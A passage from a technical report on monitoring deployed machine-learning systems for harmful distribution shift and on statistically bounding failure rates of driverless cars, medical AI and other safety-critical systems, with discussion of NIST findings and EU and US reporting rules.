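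A gambler can bet on this by multiplying her money by 1.5 − p after each case. A p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of 1.45, and 0.9 gives 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is 1. The game is then fair, which makes her money what mathematicians call a martingale, and Ville's inequality applies again.

Such a game also pays off when the mix of patients changes harmlessly. Prinster and colleagues therefore run a second game that uses only the inputs. When its winnings show that the inputs have changed, the method starts to estimate importance weights and applies them to the earlier cases:

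$$p=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[\mathbf 1\{s_i>s_{\text{new}}\}+u\,\mathbf 1\{s_i=s_{\text{new}}\}\bigr]$$

Here s_i is the size of the error on case i, the weights w_i add up to 1, the sum includes the new case, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the weights are right and a given input still means the same thing, the p-values are evenly spread again and the main game stops paying. The two games together suggest a diagnosis, which the researchers illustrate with a sepsis model that uses only age:

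| Game on inputs | Game on weighted errors | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Does not pay | Harmless change in inputs | More young adults, whose risk is easy to predict |
| Pays | Pays | Change in inputs too large to correct for | Patients much older than those in the training data |
| Does not pay | Pays | Concept shift | A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children |

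This diagnosis can fail when two things change at once. In April 2020, hospitals had sicker patients, and what fever indicated may also have changed. Both tests would then signal a change, and the hospital would attribute the whole problem to the mix of patients, even though concept shift caused part of it.

To measure speed, Prinster and colleagues simulated harmful concept shifts in three public datasets and counted the cases between each shift and the alarm. They compared their method with the one by Podkopaev and Ramdas, both in a version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% and in a version with restarts, which allows one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average:

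| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the 1% limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast. With restarts, the difference was small for medical spending and absent for bike rentals, although WATCH needed much less computation. Unlike the method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, WATCH could also raise an alarm when a concept shift makes the model more accurate, because it can bet on unusually large p-values as well as small ones.

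WATCH needs accurate weights and a label for every case it bets on. It also requires that a new case not depend on the order in which earlier cases arrived. The paper omitted this condition from a theorem until its fifth version, which adds it along with a three-case counterexample. Prinster and colleagues explain that the condition holds automatically in the setting they tested, where cases are independent, so their experimental results remain valid. The condition may not hold in a hospital where earlier alerts change how staff treat later patients.

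### Late and missing labels

If labels arrive a month late, even the best sequential test will raise its alarm at least a month late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a monitor that checked for a fall in precision raised an alarm soon after the decline began when labels were immediate. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

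Late labels can also make performance estimates misleading. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days. A death is recorded at once, but a patient can't be counted as a survivor until day 30. After ten days, the hospital would therefore have labels only for patients who had died. It should evaluate the model only on patients whose 30 days are over, and leave out more recent patients even if they have already died.

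Where labels are expensive, the hospital can pay for a few and estimate the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second model as a judge. Suppose the judge marks 8% of a chatbot's 1,500 answers as wrong. Experts check another 100 answers and find 10 errors, while the judge finds only 7 in the same 100. The judge's rate is 3 percentage points too low on these answers, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the judge is poor, and a good judge makes it more precise than an estimate from the 100 expert labels alone.

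In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. A language model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. In a test on images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for true labels alone. The judge shortened the delay by 12% in the first case and 20% in the second, a useful but modest gain. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is more than most hospitals would accept, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The true labels also have to come from a random sample, because the correction will be wrong if doctors check only the answers that look suspicious.

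Some methods use no new labels. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model on old labelled data to predict where the deployed model makes large errors, then track the share of new cases that the second model flags. The second model was inaccurate, explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors, but it separated large errors from small ones fairly well. On shifted data, it caught 40% to 90% of the large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

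The guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrong flags do not become more common after the shift. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption, in tests that mostly reintroduced kinds of cases they had removed from the training data. Even when the assumption holds, the monitor may still miss a harmful shift. The second model uses only the inputs, so it can miss concept shift, as runtime monitors can. To detect such a change, a hospital has to keep paying for some labels.

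### What NIST found

Few of these monitoring methods have been tested in real use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. It found no formal evaluation for 45 of the 78, only offline or controlled tests for 24, and an evaluation in live use for nine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 44 studies, many of which proposed a design or prototype without testing it under realistic conditions.

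The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners what stands in their way. Its report NIST AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025. Staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts attended. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The examples here come from cases described earlier:

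| Category | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A sepsis model's error rate |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Slow image uploads in Thai clinics |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Nurses who stop responding to alerts |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Altered stop signs |
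| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Driverless cars that pass school buses |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | A flattering chatbot with 500 million users |

Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale. They said they lacked reliable correct answers to check its outputs against, and asked whether anyone had measured how well the system performed at the start. Without that baseline, a hospital can still test whether the model's inputs have changed, but it has no earlier error rate to compare with the current one.

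Rao and colleagues list more gaps for human factors than for any other category. Human factors also came up more often among participants than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Developers know little about who uses their systems, what those people are trying to do, or how their behaviour changes over time. One participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so a developer who relied on surveys would hear mostly from dissatisfied users.

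Participants also described information sharing about incidents as immature. They did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and they saw little reason for companies to report incidents. A company that discloses an incident faces lawsuits and bad publicity, while its competitors learn from the disclosure without facing either. Voluntary sharing is therefore likely to remain patchy.

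The NIST report catalogues difficulties well, but it does not measure how common they are or recommend a particular test or threshold. NIST's *New Report*, a summary published on 9 March 2026, still lists how often to monitor as an open question. The sample-size formula gives part of the answer, since a hospital that labels 50 cases a day cannot detect a one-point rise within a week, however often it checks.

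### Who must monitor and report

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on the subject. Article 72 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, usually its developer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

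Those duties matter only once the rules for high-risk systems apply, and the EU postponed these rules in its 2026 Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Even then, providers will send their incident reports to authorities that do not have to publish them, and the public will have no right to read the monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

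In the United States, outsiders can learn more about driverless cars. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they must report the most serious crashes within five days and less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, so anyone can count a company's reported crashes and read about many of them, though companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details as confidential. The files do not include how far the cars drove, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere, often from the company.

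The order covers only crashes. Companies do not have to report when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus or drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, although such events can reveal a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt. The data also depend on companies' honesty, as Cruise's incomplete report showed.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. The database works best when a device visibly breaks. When an AI system misses a tumour, nobody can report the miss until someone finds the tumour, checks what the software did and recognises a possible malfunction. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its reports alone.

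In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including how to detect drift. A request for comment places no duty on manufacturers, and patients still have no general way to find out whether the AI system that reads their scans performs as well as it did when the FDA reviewed it.

### Incident databases

Outside government, several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. Rao and colleagues mention the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database from the Partnership on AI, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. They cite a finding that each database uses its own criteria, so the same event may count as an incident in one but not another. A workshop participant observed that what gets recorded depends heavily on news coverage.

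These databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure happen. An engineer who reads about cars that mistook a closed lane for an open one can add that situation to her tests. They are much less useful for judging whether a system is getting safer. If reports about a chatbot double in a year, the chatbot may have become worse, gained twice as many users or received more press coverage.

People are least likely to notice gradual declines in performance. Suppose the error rate of a diagnostic model used on 100,000 patients a year rises from 2% to 3%. The model then makes 1,000 more mistakes a year, but each one looks like the mistakes it made before, so no single patient or doctor could tell that anything had changed. Only someone who regularly compares the model's outputs with the true outcomes could discover the decline, and for most systems that is the developer or the organisation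 that uses them.

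## Estimating failure rates from tests and operating experience

Monitoring can reveal that a system fails more often than it used to, but people deciding whether to deploy it first need to know how often it fails. Developers often have no observed cases of the most dangerous failures. A car that has driven a million miles without killing anyone has an observed death rate of zero, though its true rate is surely higher. Those miles can only support a failure bound, an upper limit on the rate that holds with a stated confidence.

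### What a test without failures shows

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want this probability to be at most some small number α:

$$(1-p)^n\le\alpha\quad\text{when}\quad n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so n must be about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. For 99% confidence, n must be about 4.6/p.

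Here 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of p or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below p. That chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that the two kinds of confidence mean radically different things, although people use both to make the same decisions.

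Each failure increases the number of trials needed. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need about 4.7/p trials if one fails and 6.3/p if two fail. These figures hold only if the failure rate stays the same, someone notices every failure, and the trials are independent. Repeated images of the same runway, for example, are not independent trials.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

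*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. 100 cars driving continuously at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance (Strigini, 2021).

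Waymo's fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in 2025, and at that rate it would need less than three years to cover 275 million miles. But a car as safe as the average human driver would cause three deaths over that distance on average, and would have a 5% chance of passing the test by causing none. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. The test therefore suits only cars that are far safer than the average human driver.

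A smaller improvement takes much more driving to demonstrate. If cars are 20% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars more than 220 years. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43, a difference roughly large enough that it can't be put down to luck.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

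Aviation has an even stricter target. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none should happen in the operating life of an aircraft type, and engineers translate this into at most one per billion flight hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*) and Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*) argued that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets such a target. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

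Shorter tests provide very little evidence about rates this low. Software that fails once in a million hours is 1,000 times worse than the target, but it has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a rule from Littlewood and Strigini that, after n hours without a failure and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is only about 50%. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, that chance is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half for large n.

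A separate safety monitor does not remove the problem. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular car it protects. A monitor that catches 99% of one car's dangerous decisions may catch far fewer of another's, so developers would have to test each car and monitor together.

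Western aviation authorities accept evidence that developers followed strict engineering practices, and do not ask for statistical proof that software is safe enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good engineering and independent checks, including statistical tests, but usually for systems that don't have to be extremely reliable on their own because other layers of defence back them up. In both cases, much of the regulators' confidence comes from knowing how a system was built. That knowledge is harder to get with machine learning, because engineers can't inspect a trained network line by line. But developers usually know something about a system before they test it on the road, and Bayesian methods can take this into account.

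### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior. They may have good reasons to be 80% confident that a system meets its design goal, but no idea how to divide the other 20% among worse failure rates. If they choose a prior for mathematical convenience, the result may depend more on that choice than on the evidence.

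Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. Mathematicians then work out which complete prior, among all those that fit this partial belief, leads to the lowest confidence after the test. Let ε be the design goal, θ the confidence that the system meets it, and p the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the true rate X is at most p is at least

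$$P(X\le p\mid n)\;\ge\;\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose engineers are 80% confident that a warehouse robot fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, and want to show that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst prior is the one that leaves them least confident after a test without failures. It puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a better robot would be more likely to pass. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, because a much worse robot would be more likely to fail. A robot with the lower failure rate has an 84% chance of completing 1,731 tasks without a failure, and one with the higher rate has about an 18% chance. If the robot does complete them without a failure, the engineers' confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 tasks becomes 0.8 × 0.84/(0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.18), or about 95%.

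The zero-failure bound, which uses no prior belief, requires 2,995 tasks. If the engineers' prior confidence were only 30%, the conservative method would require 4,211. The conservative method therefore requires fewer tasks when prior evidence is strong, but it can require more than the zero-failure bound when that evidence is weak.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car meets its design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor starts with no estimate of how likely even lower death rates are.

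With the same 90% belief, showing a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes about 190 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one. The worst prior after a death puts the 90% on the cars being so safe that a death is almost impossible, so the death looks like strong evidence for the other 10%, in which the cars are dangerous. Zhao and colleagues assumed that no car could do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If that limit were one in 10¹² miles, the requirement would fall to 2.2 billion miles. The result is a poor guide to what a company should do after its first fatal crash because it depends so much on this limit, which nobody knows.

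Assessors also can't reuse a worst-case prior for a different question. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior that is pessimistic about a bound on the failure rate can be optimistic about the average rate, so an assessor trying to be careful may be falsely reassured.

### Building confidence from early operation

A city considering ten driverless buses may only need to know whether they are likely to get through their first year without an accident, rather than have a bound for the next billion miles. Bishop and colleagues answer such questions by starting with the probability that a system has no dangerous design fault, then calculating how much accident-free operation would justify a further period of use.

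The table shows how confident an assessor must be at the start that the system has no such fault, in order to reach a given confidence that the next period will be free of accidents:

| Length of next period compared with past operation | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times as long | 86% | 93% | 99% |
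| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Again the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor hasn't specified. If the initial confidence is 90% and the next period is five times as long as the period so far, the worst case is a fault that had about a 30% chance of causing an accident by now. A more frequent fault would probably have caused one already, and a rarer fault would probably take longer to cause one. Even in the worst case, the chance of an accident in the next period is only 6%.

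A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. With 92% initial confidence, a fleet of constant size that has run for a year without an accident can run for five more at 95% confidence. If the company has added vehicles at a steady rate from the start and continues to do so, that period is less than a year and a half. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month. The period covered drops to about ten months when production begins. If the factory adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15 months. A company can therefore limit its risk by slowing production.

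The method works best for simple vehicles in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, where a complete absence of dangerous faults is believable. It is not believable for a car in city traffic, so Bishop and colleagues use the method there only as an approximation during early tests, when the distance driven is so short that a very low accident rate is almost equivalent to zero. A single accident removes all the confidence gained, because it proves that the system has a fault. They consider this reasonable early on, since a car that meets a target of less than one crash per 100 million kilometres is very unlikely to crash in its first 100,000.

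According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to building confidence from operation alone, but accepts the approach if there are good reasons for confidence beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but find this acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable in every period. Whether it is tolerable depends on the initial confidence. As the bottom row of the table shows, an assessor must have been 95% sure at the start to be 95% sure about a period 100 times as long as the past. Experts have been badly wrong about systems they had checked at great expense. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in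 *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as further examples.

### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems with statistical bounds. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and specify which disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then have to show, by random sampling, that the system meets the target. The authority would therefore have to state openly how many failures it will accept, which current AI laws do not require.

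Their example is a camera system for automatic emergency braking, with aviation's target of one failure in a billion. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples this takes at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the inequality limits the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more:

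$$P(\text{true average}\ge\text{measured average}+t)\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

Even if the system never fails in the test, t has to be 10⁻⁹. Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2\times(10^{-9})^2}\approx2.3\times10^{18}$$

The zero-failure bound needs only ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion, images. A computer that tests 1,000 images a second would finish in 53 days, but testing the number required by Hoeffding's inequality would take it 73 million years. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% failure rate would produce, while a system that almost never fails has almost no variation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and may keep safe systems from getting a certificate. At this target, it would keep all systems from getting one.

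A developer could solve this by switching to the zero-failure bound, which also holds for scores between 0 and 1 if every score is zero. The procedure would still leave out errors on undisturbed images, because it starts from images that the network already classifies correctly and measures how often disturbances change the answer. The test also measures a rate per image, while the target is a rate per hour of operation. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if any misread image could cause a failure, the rate per image would have to be about 36,000 times lower than the hourly target.

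For each image, the method also fits a normal curve to the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer, and estimates the chance of an error from the tail of the curve. A chance of one in a billion is six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples are too few to check whether the curve still fits that far out. Levy and Perl report that the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks. That is accurate enough to estimate a failure rate of 10%, but an error of even a tenth of a percentage point is a million times the braking target. The method may be useful for less strict targets, where developers can check the tail directly.

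### Waymo's crashes and human benchmarks

Deaths are so rare that researchers can compare injury rates sooner than death rates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (87% to 99%). On its safety website, Waymo reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

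The interval for serious injuries is wide because so few occurred. Two crashes where human drivers would have had 13 would give roughly the same interval. The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Even if nobody had died in 127 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

Waymo employees carried out the study and the company supplied the mileage, though outsiders can check many of the crashes in federal reports. The choice of benchmark is a more serious problem. Koopman and Widen argue that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a standard, partly because it is hard to find a like-for-like human driver for comparison. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. If sober people in new cars had half as many serious crashes as the average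 driver, Waymo's 85% reduction would shrink to 70%, and the interval would run from a 98% reduction to a 22% increase. The reduction at intersections would remain clear, at 92% with an interval of 74% to 98%.

The peer-reviewed figures also predate Waymo's public freeway service, so they provide little evidence about driving at freeway speeds. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than the average driver on city streets. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths as well, but the cars haven't yet driven enough miles to demonstrate it.

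### Why a good average can hide a dangerous failure

Even if the overall failure rate is low, the rate in rare situations can be high. If a situation makes up a share π of all driving and the overall failure rate is at most p, the rate in that situation can be as high as p/π. Suppose a fleet has at most one serious failure per million miles, and one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone. The cars could then have a serious failure as often as once every 100 construction-zone miles and still meet the overall limit.

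Koopman (2023) imagines driverless cars that halve American road deaths to 20,000 a year, but with every victim a pedestrian. He also imagines cars that save lives overall but, because of an easily fixed defect, are ten times as likely as human drivers to kill children crossing the road. Few people would accept these deaths just because total deaths fell. He says the cases are extreme, but Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed lanes involved specific faults of this kind.

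Developers can instead estimate a separate failure rate for each situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for driverless cars. In the example above, the 100 million miles include only 10,000 miles of construction zones, so even with no failures there, the bound is 3 failures per 10,000 such miles. A developer could get the same bound from 10,000 miles on a test track with cones, if the track resembled real construction zones closely enough. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to sample critical situations more often than they occur, if the testers adjust the results with precise mathematical arguments.

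Operating records can support an estimate of failure rates only if they distinguish one kind of failure from another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. In their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervened needlessly twice and missed a danger twice. A log that recorded only "four errors" would also be consistent with four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors with such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative. Better records take work, because when a car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

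### Whether evidence carries over to a new version

Companies update their cars' software many times while they collect these miles. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, an online essay, warns that every software update can weaken predictions based on past data. Discarding the old miles after each update would be cautious but wasteful, since most of the software usually stays the same. Counting all the old miles in full assumes that no update makes a car worse.

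Zhao and colleagues calculated what lies between these extremes. Their assessor has seen the old version drive 69 million miles without a death, which, with the 90% prior belief described above, is just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. How many more miles the new version must drive without a death depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

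| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

An assessor who is 80% confident needs more miles for the new version than the 69 million needed for the old one. The calculation assumes a 90% belief that the old version meets the design goal, but it assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If the engineers have equally good reasons to believe that the new version meets the goal, they should say so and assess it directly.

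More miles with the old version can even increase the number of miles the new version needs. The worst-case prior includes a small chance that the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it dangerous. A very long record without a death gives more weight to this chance of a dangerous update, because it makes a nearly perfect old version more likely. Miles driven before the update cannot rule out this possibility, because they are evidence only about the old version.

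An update that repairs a known fault should usually make a car safer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults improves safety in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Bishop and colleagues are less sure that this holds for machine learning, where repairs may just make the failure rate fluctuate.

A company's record with earlier updates can help justify its confidence in the next one. If 40 updates in a row had left its cars no less safe, the zero-failure bound would put the share of harmful updates below about 7%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 consecutive harmless updates. Waymo would have had to restart its count after the update behind its school-bus recall.

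## Carrying an estimate over to changed conditions

A car's surroundings can change while its software stays the same. A company that has a bound on its cars' failure rate in Phoenix may want to rely on it in Boston, or in Phoenix after the city starts rebuilding its freeways. The miles already driven support using the bound there only if the company also assumes a limit on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones.

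### Two bounds on the new risk

One possible assumption is a limit on how much more common anything can become. Importance weighting, described earlier, writes the new risk as an average over the old cases, each weighted by its new frequency divided by its old one, P_T/P_S. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and M is the largest of these weights, the new risk is at most M times the old one:

$$R_T(f)=\sum_{x,y}P_S(x,y)\,\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}\,L(f(x),y)\;\le\;M\,R_S(f),\qquad M=\max_{x,y}\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}$$

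For continuous quantities such as speed, the P's are densities and the sum becomes an integral. In the hospital that cancelled planned operations, the share of severely ill patients tripled and no other group's share grew, so M is 3. The old error rate was 10%, so the new one can be at most 30%. It was actually 20%, and it would have reached 30% if all the old errors had been on severely ill patients.

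The other assumption limits the total amount of change. Subtracting the old risk from the new one gives

$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)=\sum_{x,y}\bigl(P_T(x,y)-P_S(x,y)\bigr)L(f(x),y)\;\le\sum_{P_T>P_S}\bigl(P_T(x,y)-P_S(x,y)\bigr)=d_{TV}$$

Terms for cases that became rarer are zero or negative, so dropping them cannot make the sum smaller. The loss in the remaining terms is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot make the sum smaller either. The result is the total variation distance, d_TV, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the hospital, 40% of the patients moved from one group to the other, so the new error rate is at most 10% + 40% = 50%.

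For rare failures, the two bounds can differ greatly. Suppose a car fails on one trip in 10,000, and rain goes from 10% of trips to 30%. The ratio bound is 3 failures in 10,000 trips, while the total variation bound is about 2,001, because it includes the case where the car fails on every additional rainy trip. If instead 1% of trips now involve something that never happened during testing, M is infinite and the ratio bound is useless, but the total variation bound still holds, at 101 failures in 10,000 trips.

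Both numbers depend on cases together with their outcomes, so inputs alone can't establish either. For instance, the two hospitals with identical patients but different definitions of sepsis have a total variation distance of 40%, which their patients' records alone would not reveal.

Even new inputs can go unnoticed. A situation that makes up one case in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000 cases, yet it could double the failure rate of the car above. A company therefore usually has to assume a value for M or d_TV, and should state it next to the bound. Estimating M from data adds a second source of error. If the old bound and the limit on M each hold with 95% confidence, their product is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence.

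### The unforeseen share

The total variation bound is easiest to interpret when new situations are added to the old ones. Suppose a share λ of future use consists of situations that nobody foresaw, and the rest has the same mix as the tests. (This λ is the π_u of the earlier formula and has nothing to do with the term in the Ben-David bound.) The system fails at a rate of at most p in the known part. In the unforeseen part it might fail every time, so

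$$R\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda$$

With p = 0.0001 and λ = 1%, the bound is 0.000099 + 0.01, or about 0.0101, which is about a hundred times p. Making the system ten times as reliable in known situations would lower the bound by less than 1%, while halving λ would almost halve it. To keep the bound below 2 failures in 10,000, the developer would have to show that unforeseen situations make up no more than about 1 case in 10,000.

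The worst case is usually too pessimistic, since a driverless car will get through many unfamiliar situations by slowing down or following the car in front. But developers have no tests of those situations, so they can only try to estimate λ.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't yet seen. I. J. Good published a solution in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Count the kinds that have appeared exactly once, f₁, and divide by the number of observations, n:

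$$\hat\lambda=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a developer has recorded 50,000 driving situations, and 100 kinds of situation appeared exactly once. The estimate is 100/50,000, or 0.2%. If p is 0.0001, the bound on the overall failure rate is about 0.0021, or 21 times p.

This works because, if one of the 50,000 observations is set aside at random, its kind is missing from the other 49,999 only if that kind appeared exactly once, which has a chance of 100 in 50,000, or 0.2%. The next observation is in almost the same position, because it too is one random draw compared with about 50,000 others. The small difference between 49,999 and 50,000 causes a bias that falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). The estimate also has random error. If 50 kinds had appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a margin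 of about 0.06 percentage points, so a careful developer would use 0.26%.

The argument requires independent observations. If a camera saved every scene as two consecutive images, each kind would appear at least twice, and the estimate would be zero no matter how much the camera had missed. The developer should reduce each encounter to one observation before counting.

Good–Turing also requires the next observation to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. It doesn't assume that testers have seen every kind of situation, so it can estimate the share of rare things that already existed, such as an overturned lorry or a horse on the freeway, but not the share of things that didn't exist when the developer collected the data, such as COVID-19 patients for data from early 2019.

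Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used 1,533 five-second recordings from people wearing motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity, such as walking, gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

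That last figure shows how sparse data become when developers distinguish more conditions, but it is not a Good–Turing estimate. Pal and colleagues calculated it from observed frequencies, which give every unseen kind a share of zero. Each recording also overlapped the next by half, so the observations were not independent.

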